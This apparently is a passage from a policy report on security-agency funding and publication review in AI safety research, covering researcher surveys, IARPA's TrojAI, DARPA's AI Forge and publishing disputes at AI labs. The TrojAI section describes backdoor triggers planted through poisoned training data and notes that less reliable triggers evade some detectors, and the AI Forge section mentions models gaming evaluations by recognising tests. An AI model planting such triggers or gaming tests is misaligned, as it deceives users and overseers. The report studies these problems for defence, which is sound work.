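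Other recent surveys cover government pressure in general. *Scholars worldwide pushed towards ‘mission-orientated’ research* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reported a poll by the publisher Elsevier in which 67% of 3,234 researchers felt more pressure to work on "mission-orientated" topics than in recent years. *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield, 2026) reported a survey of American academics by the research group Ithaka S+R, in which 11% said that policies restricting research were pushing them to leave their state, academia or the country. Those policies included state laws on how academics may discuss subjects such as race, so the figure is weak evidence about the effects of security rules.

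### Willingness depends on the purpose

Older surveys asked about defence work. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and received 160 replies, a 4% response rate. They asked whether people felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project with Defense Department funding. About 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and less than a quarter negative.

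The answers changed a great deal when the survey described a particular project. Aiken and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five hypothetical contracts. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 18 were willing to work on it, compared with 8 of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers. The groups were tiny, but the gap was large, and respondents showed a similar preference for humanitarian work in a second pair of projects involving American allies.

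Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found the same pattern among academic and industry researchers. In autumn 2019, they contacted 3,030 people with papers at two leading AI conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each person saw two of three military uses and said whether they supported other researchers working on them:

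| Military use | Strongly opposed | Average, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
| Logistics | 6% | 0.5 |

AI safety research was not one of the options. It would probably attract less opposition than weapons work, since about 40% of Aiken and colleagues' respondents said that a defensive purpose, or a stronger commitment to safety, would make them more willing to take defence money. A majority said they would be more willing if the money funded only basic research.

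Some critics think the "basic research" label is misleading. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examined the Defense Department's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023. According to the summary in *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026), Widder and colleagues argue that the label shields scientists from moral blame while still drawing them into military aims. For example, some calls for basic research favoured proposals that would train students for defence jobs. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, two AI researchers in Montreal, urge colleagues to refuse military money where they can, though they accept that junior researchers have less freedom to do so. Their paper presents the objectors' case but does not measure how many people agree with it.

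A later RAND survey also found less hostility than the press had suggested. Edwards (2022) reported in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use* that Silicon Valley employees, defence contractors' staff and university alumni had fairly similar attitudes to military AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which ran the 2020 survey, compared the two surveys in *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* and concluded that most technology workers in both were comfortable with defence projects. That conclusion is generous given the responses to CSET's general question, which were only 38% positive, though 64% of respondents were willing to take on the particular contract they read about.

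### Clearances, publication limits and trust

Aiken and colleagues also asked people to give, in their own words, the best reason for refusing a defence project. Fifty-nine per cent mentioned doing harm. The next most common answers were about constraints on research, including being unable to publish, and about money and bureaucracy. When people chose from a list instead, they most often picked discomfort with how the department might use the work, and they also often picked clearances and publishing restrictions.

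Only one of the 17 people who felt negative about defence work chose security clearances as a drawback, compared with a significantly larger share of the 34 who felt positive. A security agency will mostly recruit from the second group, so clearance rules may put off people it could otherwise hire. Publication limits seem to matter less. Fewer people said that relaxing them would make them more willing to do defence work than said so about a humanitarian purpose or basic research.

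Opinions also varied by agency. Of the 67 people who rated several agencies, most viewed DARPA favourably, while the NSA's average rating was slightly unfavourable, even though both agencies belong to the Defense Department. The survey did not establish why the ratings differed, but researchers who accept DARPA's money may not feel the same about the NSA's.

Zhang and colleagues asked how much people trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI "in the best interests of the public". On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73. The American public had given it 1.56 in a similar survey the year before. The researchers gave scientific associations more than 2 and the European Union 1.98.

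The same researchers were much more favourable to prepublication review, and 59% agreed that research institutions should practise it. But the survey question described this as serious discussion of "the ethical implications of publication" within universities, companies and governments that do AI research, and did not mention sending a manuscript to an outside security agency. Given how little these researchers trusted the military, many might have answered differently if it had.

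Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to have higher priority, were more likely to support prepublication review. Safety researchers may therefore accept it more readily than other AI researchers, at least from their own institutions. Most respondents (84%) thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Fewer people would therefore object to withholding a model than to withholding the idea behind it.

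These answers predate the disputes of 2026. In February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the AI company Anthropic to give the military broader access to its models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a Change Research poll of 1,541 registered voters, found that nearly half sided with Anthropic. AI researchers may have become warier of the Pentagon since 2019, or more used to working with it, but the poll does not show which because it surveyed voters.

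### Work that people gave up

The best survey evidence on self-censorship comes from a dispute over health research. In 2003, a congressman tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. Congressional staff then mistakenly sent NIH a list of more than 250 grants, most of them for work on sex or drug use, held by 157 researchers. NIH reviewed and defended all the grants, and nobody lost funding.

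Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the 162 researchers whose grants had come under attack, then surveyed all of them. Of the 82 who replied (51%), about half had removed "red flag" words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from later applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or not renewed them. Four people had changed jobs because of the dispute, one of whom had left academic research.

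The response rate was high enough to set a rough minimum. Even if none of the 80 people who didn't reply had changed anything, about 26% of the whole group would have removed words and about 9% would have dropped a study. But these figures rely on people correctly remembering their reasons two or three years later. Kempner also had no comparison group, though she counted only changes that people blamed on the dispute.

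Public criticism was apparently enough to change these researchers' plans, since no official had censored them or read their manuscripts. An agency's private request might have less effect because it would not embarrass anyone, or more if the researcher depended on the agency for money. Criticism made some of Kempner's respondents more determined to finish and publicise their work, though even they censored themselves.

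The missing words also made the grants harder to find in NIH's public database, so Kempner could not use it to check whether funding for the subject had fallen. If an agency published a list of sensitive topics, AI researchers could cause the same problem by changing their titles to avoid those topics. Anyone comparing listed with unlisted topics might then mistake the new titles for a decline in work on the listed ones.

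Fear of investigation can also discourage researchers from seeking government money. In 2018, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative against economic espionage. It investigated about 150 academic scientists, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Among all respondents, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

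Of the people avoiding grants, 84% feared legal trouble over mistakes on forms, and 66% worried that having Chinese collaborators would bring them under suspicion. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want to avoid federal money. A funder could reduce the fear of legal trouble with clear forms and a chance to correct honest errors, without relaxing secrecy rules.

Xie and colleagues warned that their figures probably exaggerate the harm. They had no national list to sample randomly from, so they relied on volunteers recruited through an Asian American scholars' group. Respondents also had other reasons to feel unwelcome, and 83% had been insulted outside work in the previous year. The researchers found that these experiences did not fully explain the wish to leave.

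### What security practitioners think

A recent survey found officials more cautious about speed and secrecy than might be expected. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports on 111 people surveyed between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, supported the survey. About 87% of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, and the think tank reports that 21% had experience in the intelligence agencies.

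Asked how to balance speed and safety in AI development, 38% of respondents chose a balanced approach, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. They rated testing models as the best way to reduce catastrophic risk. Their views on weapons and surveillance were fairly close to those of AI researchers in 2019. A majority (56%) wanted to ban lethal autonomy without human authorisation, and 52% wanted to ban the use of AI in mass surveillance.

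Many of the practitioners also said the government was short of people who understood AI, and one complained that military data sat in separate systems with "classification issues". According to Cybersecurity Dive, the practitioners worried that officials depend on AI companies for expertise and cannot verify what the companies tell them. Officials in that position would struggle to judge whether a safety paper was dangerous. Secret testing of models might give them some of the expertise they lack.

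National security practitioners may also see more danger than specialists do. In the survey, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons or would do so within three years. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Melissa Hopkins of Johns Hopkins University, who had found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or work in laboratories. The practitioners may know about threats that the biologists have never seen, or they may underestimate how hard the laboratory work is. If they underestimate it, security reviewers would raise more false alarms than scientists would.

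The two surveys don't support a similar contrast over losing control of AI, because they asked different questions, two years apart. The practitioners' median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Only 3% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry, but a researcher could think the risk substantial and still worry more about misinformation.

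### Intentions, conduct and missing answers

People often do less than they say in surveys that they would. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. When Google took on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for image-recognition software, thousands of employees signed a protest letter in 2018, but only a small number resigned. This is an imperfect test because Maven was not an autonomous weapon. Many people also don't know who is paying. Only 17% of Aiken and colleagues' respondents said they always knew the source of a project's funding.

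Kempner's respondents could not easily act on their fears, because few other funders could support large studies. A quarter said they were more likely to look for money outside NIH, yet all but eight of the 82 had already applied to NIH again. Likewise, Xie and colleagues found that relatively few Chinese-American scientists had returned to China. The number returning each year rose faster after 2018 in most fields, but it had already been climbing steadily for years. They also noted that applications to the National Science Foundation fell by 28% among Asian American scientists between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17% overall. Most of that period came before the China Initiative.

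Missing answers can change a result even more. If people with negative views of defence work were half as likely as others to answer Aiken and colleagues' survey, the true share of negative views would be about 37% instead of 23%, and opponents would outnumber supporters. Removing the mention of national security from some invitations made no clear difference to the response rate, which is mildly reassuring. Fear can also keep people away. Three of the researchers Kempner approached refused because they thought someone might subpoena their answers.

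Interviews and publication records agree most closely on the effects of the NIH investigations of ties to China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that output fell among scientists with Chinese collaborators. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists for the paper. Most said the investigations had harmed their research and that they were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Two had lost access to NIH funding for several years. Most of the 12 had existing or planned links with China, so they were more exposed than the average scientist, but their accounts help explain the measured decline.

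The evidence is more mixed on whether restrictions shrink a field. Surveys like Kempner's and Xie's focus on people already under pressure, so they naturally find some who want to leave. Anthrax and Ebola research also lost people faster after 2001, but it kept gaining newcomers, whom a survey of established researchers would have missed. Such a survey would also miss students who quietly chose another subject, and they are hard to find in publication records too.

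Kempner's figures give a rough idea of how much work scrutiny might deter, for which the earlier formula used an invented figure of 5%. If the researchers she surveyed who didn't reply were no more affected than those who did, between 9% and 17% of the whole group dropped a study. These percentages count people rather than useful work, and someone who abandons one study may carry on with several others or replace it with something just as valuable.

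## Security-agency funding of AI safety research

None of these surveys included a question about whether AI researchers would take a security agency's money for safety work, but American intelligence officials have been offering it since 2019. That May, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies, called for proposals for its TrojAI programme. IARPA published the final results in January 2026.

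### IARPA's search for hidden triggers

TrojAI dealt with trojans, which are hidden flaws that someone plants in an AI model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small patch in a picture, and then does what the attacker intended. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who tampers with an intrusion detector's training data, which could train it to ignore any traffic containing the trigger. Organisations often use models that others have trained, so IARPA wanted a way to check a finished model without seeing how its makers had built it.

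NIST trained models with and without trojans, and teams from universities and companies wrote programs to tell them apart. Some programs looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. These were fast but worked less well on larger models. Others worked backwards to find an input that would set off a trojan, which took more computing but worked better on larger models. Large language models remained an unsolved problem, and nobody found a way to remove a trojan and be certain it was gone.

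IARPA has published some results that could help an attacker. Four detection programs scored perfectly on language models whose triggers almost always worked, but when researchers tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did about as well as random guessing. An attacker could use this finding by planting a less reliable trigger.

IARPA also released datasets and had NIST run a public leaderboard, although Reese and colleagues admitted that they had engaged outside researchers less than they had hoped. Their report lists the programme's publications. This is good evidence that intelligence agencies can fund open research, but the list cannot show whether anyone withheld a paper. A later IARPA programme, BENGAL, looks for weaknesses in language models, including bias, false statements and leaks of sensitive information.

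### The AI Forge agenda

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a larger effort led by DARPA, the defence research agency. DARPA and the NSF announced the effort, called AI Forge, on 1 June 2026. Their partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models.

DARPA's roadmap, *AI Forge*, sets out research problems that were agreed at a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence bodies. Universities are supposed to do the research, but DARPA did not mention any among the participants. The roadmap lists five problems in each of three areas, which are interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability means working out why a model behaves as it does. Control means making sure that a model does what people intend, and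 that they can correct or contain it if it does not. Adversarial robustness means keeping a model reliable while someone is attacking it.

Each area mixes problems that any AI developer might have with others that mainly concern soldiers and spies:

| Area | A general safety problem | A problem for security agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find which internal mechanism causes a decision | Explain a model's behaviour to operators in different military roles |
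| Control | Make a model notice when it is unsure and ask for help | Stop an AI agent leaking data between levels of classification |
| Adversarial robustness | Limit the damage from poisoned training data | Keep a group of agents on its mission after an enemy subverts some of them |

Much of the roadmap would look familiar to civilian safety researchers. DARPA wants secure test environments designed for agents that may have goals their operators did not intend, and evaluations that a model cannot game by recognising that it is being tested.

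### Money, computers and competition

A university can enter one proposal per round in DARPA's AI Forge programme, on one problem, with a letter of support from its administration. A governing council chooses which teams may pitch and then picks the winners. In its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and to last up to a year. It planned several awards a year but gave no total budget. The first round capped projects at $1.5 million each, including salaries and overheads, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website.

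Projects can also receive computing power on top of the grant. This may be worth more to some teams than the grant itself, because universities can rarely afford to work with the largest models. Applicants estimate how much cloud computing or how many model credits they need, and there is no fixed limit per project. But much interpretability research requires access to a model's weights, so credits for using a company's model would not be enough. The published answers to applicants include no promise of that access.

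Nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's request. Replying was free, committed them to nothing, and put them on a list of potential partners, so the replies do not prove the "urgent, nationwide demand" that the agency inferred from them on its programme page, DARPA's *AI Forge*. In August 2026, the programme's website showed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

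### Terms on publication

AI Forge projects must qualify as fundamental research, which DARPA normally leaves free of publication restrictions. The programme also expects researchers to license their software so that others can freely reuse it. DARPA told universities not to reply if they would not share their intellectual property with the other participants, who include AI companies. However, a permissive licence lets people who have the software pass it on, but does not require anyone to publish the software or a paper about it.

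The protection depends on the research continuing to count as fundamental. If it does not, DARPA normally uses a clause that forbids publication outside the project team without written approval from its Public Release Center. If an AI Forge team studying adversarial robustness found a passage of text that switched off the safeguards of several models, the team would probably regard the finding as ordinary science, but an official might see it as a weapon. DARPA's general terms for applicants allow it to apply restrictions where it decides the research makes them necessary.

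DARPA's rules also require the agency to review press releases about fundamental research projects, but not the papers they describe. This review could affect what the public hears about a result and when, though specialists could still read the paper.

AI Forge winners will negotiate subcontracts with Riverside Research, a nonprofit organisation, rather than sign directly with DARPA. Riverside may have to pass on some of the government's terms. In its June request, DARPA asked universities which terms usually slow down such agreements, giving publication restrictions as an example, and whether they could handle classified research. These questions do not show that AI Forge will restrict papers, but a university would need to read its subcontract to be sure.

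### Terms on nationality

Only American universities and military academies can lead AI Forge projects. In June, DARPA expected to limit project leaders and other key researchers to US citizens and permanent residents. But by August, GovSignals had told applicants that a foreign researcher on a work visa could be a technical lead, though not the principal investigator or a co-investigator.

Every foreign participant must still file a form justifying their involvement, provide two identity documents, and get approval before taking part in the pitch. This includes permanent residents, even though they may lead projects. The extra paperwork could deter eligible people. Fear of making mistakes on forms deterred many of the scientists Xie and colleagues surveyed.

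DARPA's rules vary between programmes. In August 2026, its *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026) invited proposals in many fields, including mathematics and systems that combine people and AI. Foreign organisations may apply if they meet security and export rules. But a university can also receive up to $150,000 a year extra to support a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, who must be a US citizen, as must any replacement. DARPA wants this money to develop "clearable" scientists, who could later get a security clearance.

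The agencies therefore exclude some foreign researchers. How much good safety research is lost is harder to estimate, because a foreign student who cannot join one project might do equally useful work on another grant, or might leave the United States or the field.

### How the sums compare

AI Forge's grants seem small compared with other funding for AI safety. If DARPA made ten awards a year at the first-round cap, it would spend $15 million a year, not counting computing. In February 2025, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety grants over five months.

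Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the science ministry and is not an intelligence agency, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The project's backers included public research bodies, charities, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud-computing business. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million. A fund with several backers depends less on any one of them, although a company that helps to fund safety research may prefer some questions to others. Companies' own spending on safety is harder to compare because they rarely report it separately from other research.

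Larger defence funding figures cover AI in general, and most of that work may have little to do with safety. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts the agency's investment in AI since 2018 at more than $2 billion, and the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion in its 2024 budget for AI research, development and testing.

### Why agencies say they should pay

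DARPA and the NSF argue that companies neglect some important problems because solving them brings no quick commercial return. The NSF quoted Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge for DARPA, as saying that companies have the computing power and universities do the deep research, but that some work needs both. DARPA hopes that early public spending will show companies which lines of research are worth pursuing.

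The argument is strongest for problems that few customers have, such as preventing leaks between classified networks. It is weaker for interpretability and poisoned training data, which AI companies already have reasons to study. The government can still add useful work where companies are active. The earlier study of defence budgets found that government-funded research tends to increase private research in the same industry. Agencies have also funded open work in a sensitive field before, as when the NSA began funding unclassified cryptography in the early 1980s.

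TrojAI, which IARPA began planning when most AI models were small, also produced some findings that apply beyond espionage. Its researchers found that models can develop "natural trojans" by accident. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut as if someone had planted it. This finding is useful to anyone who wants a reliable model, though nobody knows whether companies or charities would have made it as soon without IARPA.

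Some people outside government make a similar case without relying on military needs. Kraprayoon (2025) argued in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* that businesses and public bodies will need confidence in AI tools before they can benefit from them, and that building this confidence requires more research. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a forum post for alignment researchers, called the programme a crucial step towards getting their work into government and military systems. If armed forces are going to use AI anyway, safety researchers may do more good by helping them than by staying away.

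### Whether the money changes the agenda

Critics fear that researchers who depend on defence money will gradually adopt defence priorities. DARPA openly wants some influence of this kind. It wrote in the AI Forge roadmap that attention to security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities that national security needs.

A funder can settle an argument before the research begins, as the roadmap's problem on continual learning shows. A system that keeps learning after its release can adapt to new conditions, but an enemy can also feed it harmful data. DARPA held that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asked researchers to make such systems secure. A researcher who thought armed forces should not use these systems at all could hardly propose a project to show that.

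Widder and colleagues found similar pressure in calls for basic research. They used search tools to choose some of 7,187 Pentagon funding documents for close reading. One fellowship was for "blue sky" ideas with no particular product in mind, but the ideas had to relate to long-term national security needs. Another basic research call was for an "Internet of Battlefield Things". These examples show what officials wanted but not how far researchers changed their plans, because people who write grant proposals often use the funder's language to describe work they already intended to do. Widder and colleagues described their study as interpretive and did not try to measure how common such wording was.

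Gururaja and colleagues (2023) studied how funding can change the way a field works. The Pentagon altered the course of academic research on language processing when it moved from long-term support to an emphasis on benchmarks. TrojAI had a similar problem. Its teams competed in a series of rounds, and Reese and colleagues reported that the teams put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors for each round, which made early detectors less useful elsewhere. AI Forge's one-year projects could likewise favour results that are quick to demonstrate.

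Funders do not always cause changes of topic. TrojAI started with image recognition and took up large language models after Meta released the weights of one to researchers in 2023. The AI Forge agenda has also changed. Its second round, described in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine problems in four areas, including a new area, AI assurance, which covers whether people can justify continuing to trust a system as conditions change. One problem is how to control AI that carries out its own research and development, a concern for many civilian researchers, and another is how to preserve a military mission against adaptive enemies. Two rounds are too few to show whether the agenda is moving toward civilian or military concerns.

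In the Air Force study of small businesses, winners gained more from open competitions than from conventional ones, which is a reason to let researchers choose their own questions. AI Forge is closer to a conventional competition, because applicants must choose from the government's list of problems. However, the study's findings may not apply to universities, and many of the listed problems are broad enough to leave researchers plenty of freedom.

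### Whether recipients can still criticise

A researcher who depends on an agency for money may hesitate to criticise it, and outsiders may discount what the researcher says in its favour. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, according to Widder and colleagues. The university's policy is that such research should normally be free of publication limits, but that does not remove the financial reason to avoid a dispute with the department.

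DARPA tells companies that joining AI Forge will "expand national security credibility", which may help them win government work. Joining could also make them less credible to people who distrust the military, including many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2019.

TrojAI's final report gives reasons for both suspicion and trust. It describes large language models as a "security crisis" and calls for more investment in AI security research, which people who run such a programme have an interest in recommending. But it also reports that the programme's detectors often failed on unfamiliar data and that doubts remained about its methods for removing trojans. Someone trying only to please a funder would probably have played down these problems.

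None of this measures how often funded researchers keep quiet. AI Forge could allow a better test, because the council will reject some teams it invites to pitch. Researchers could follow those teams and the winners for several years, comparing their topics, how much of their work they published and how often they criticised military uses of AI. With only several awards a year, detecting anything but a large effect would take many rounds.

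## Publication review at AI companies and safety groups

Researchers who turn down an agency's money can still face prepublication review, because many AI companies and some safety groups also control what their staff publish. These organizations have been withholding AI work since at least 2018 without a security agency asking them to.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It published a paper on how the program worked but released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would misuse the larger ones. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained that releasing the versions in stages allowed time to study the risks and benefits of each. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible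 they found text from three of them:

| Released in 2019 | Parameters (adjustable internal numbers) | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI made the decisions about releasing GPT-2 itself, after hearing from four outside research groups. One of them, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. But OpenAI became more willing to release the largest version because its text was only slightly more convincing than the previous version's.

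OpenAI said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. This is weak evidence that the largest version was safe, because OpenAI made the statement when it released that version. It is also weak evidence that delaying the release prevented misuse, since there may have been little to prevent.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, by August the company had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. Nobody had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size, partly because others were cautious too. The software company Hugging Face decided not to release its large version, and the team behind a similar program called Grover held back its larger models. Other developers released bigger models that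 autumn, but OpenAI kept to its timetable to provide a test case.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described a largely negative reaction from language researchers, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, one of the organisations behind Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field needed practice before it had to handle something more dangerous. The exercise held researchers back fairly little, since they had the paper from the start and waited nine months for the full model.

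### MIRI's secret research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied the theory of how to make very capable AI safe. It restricted publication much more than OpenAI did. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. This was the opposite of Directive 189's presumption of openness.

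MIRI worried that it could not tell in advance which of its ideas were dangerous. A good theory of AI safety might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation and so makes the answer more trustworthy, but does not make computers any faster. Or it might be like probability theory, which helped people invent modern machine learning. MIRI thought it could take years to find out which.

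MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its work. Its researchers had been avoiding ideas that might help someone build more powerful AI, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. MIRI based this expectation only on its researchers' impressions, and it accepted that the policy would make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get corrections from outsiders.

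Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the main secret project had "largely failed", partly because it was moving too slowly. Nate Soares, the executive director, did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Outsiders could not help him decide, because they had not seen the work.

Abram Demski, who lost his job when MIRI closed its theory team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. He acknowledged that some people at MIRI disagreed. In a forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally still called MIRI's secret project "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced essentially nothing. The same employee counted the theory team as a clear success, and many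 of that team's ideas had spread widely. Comparing the secret project with the theory team favours openness only slightly, because the secret project was always a long shot.

### Vetting at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has reviewed papers for years. Wasil and colleagues described a committee there that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported in April 2025 that the company had made its vetting stricter.

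*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarised a report that DeepMind authors now needed several approvals and that some papers had to wait six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* added that DeepMind blocked some papers, including those with sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Scientists also said that it had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its paper on the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

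All these accounts come from one newspaper, which relied mostly on anonymous sources, and the rules may have changed since. Google replaced DeepMind's leadership in 2026, although a spokesperson told Fortune that the laboratory would keep its research autonomy (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026).

The evidence that DeepMind was slow to publish safety information is firmer. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in 2025 and took three more weeks to publish a six-page description of the model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that the lawmakers complained that this document had no substantive detail about outside testing. They also objected that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part. The company defended its approach.

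Employment contracts can silence people even without prepublication review. In November 2026, DeepMind staff in London protested against clauses that banned them from criticising the company, even after they left. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relayed a *Washington Post* report that dozens had joined an internal discussion of the clauses. One employee said the purpose was "to basically intimidate people" even if the company could not enforce them. Google replied that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The staff wanted Google to change the old contracts too.

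### Disputes at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 report, left OpenAI in October 2024. He accepted that companies may reasonably limit what their staff publish but said the constraints had become too much for him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI also disbanded the team he led, which studied whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. He told colleagues that his team was caught between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four anonymous sources told *Wired* that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy, such as job losses. The company said it had only widened the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer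 Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

OpenAI has since brought in outside economists to lead their own projects part-time. They have other jobs to return to, so they probably risk less by disagreeing with the company than Cunningham did. The arrangement will address his complaint only if they can also publish results the company dislikes.

### Harm, trade secrets and reputation

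A company may withhold a paper because it could help an attacker, help a competitor or embarrass the company. Several of these reasons can apply at once. Outsiders can't tell from a paper's absence which reasons applied, and staff may not know either.

In 2023, Anthropic said that it rarely published work on making AI more capable because it did not want to speed up AI progress. The policy also keeps its methods from competitors. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, had also suggested that the industry might have to publish less because AI was becoming dangerous. When DeepMind later tightened its publication rules, the scientists who spoke to the *Financial Times* mostly blamed competition.

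The details of a restriction can help show whether a company is worried about attackers or competitors. A company worried about attackers would remove the details they could use and warn the people who could fix the problem, much as Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government about the cryptographic weaknesses they found in 2026. If competitors were the concern, it would hold back useful methods whether or not they were dangerous, and could release them once they were out of date. A six-month embargo suits this commercial purpose well but suits safety less well, because a dangerous method may be just as dangerous six months later unless someone has used the time to fix the flaw it exploits.

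Concern for reputation is easiest to recognise when a finding would help neither attackers nor competitors. Examples include an estimate of how many jobs AI might replace, or a test in which Gemini loses to a competitor, as long as the paper does not reveal how Gemini works. DeepMind's reported decision to hold back work on OpenAI's weaknesses is harder to classify, because DeepMind may have wanted to protect OpenAI's users from attack or to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI.

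Whether a company withholds research for security or to protect its reputation matters for AI safety because the most useful findings are often embarrassing. A paper showing that a company's safeguards fail could help attackers and also damage the company's reputation, so an executive can withhold it to avoid embarrassment while citing security. A security agency's request for silence would give the executive a respectable excuse. MIRI had less reason to use safety as a pretext because it had no product to protect, although secrecy also spared its unfinished ideas from criticism.

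### Proposals for review boards

Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2023 that each leading AI company set up a "catastrophic risk review board". At least one member would come from each of the teams working on technical safety, governance and security. The board would work like this:

1. Members read the abstract, skim the paper and exempt it if it is plainly harmless.
2. For the rest, the researchers fill in a questionnaire about possible misuse, the effect on competition between AI developers, and alternatives to full publication.
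3. The board recommends publishing the paper, changing it or withholding it, perhaps within two weeks.
4. The company's leaders decide, unless they have agreed to be bound by the board.

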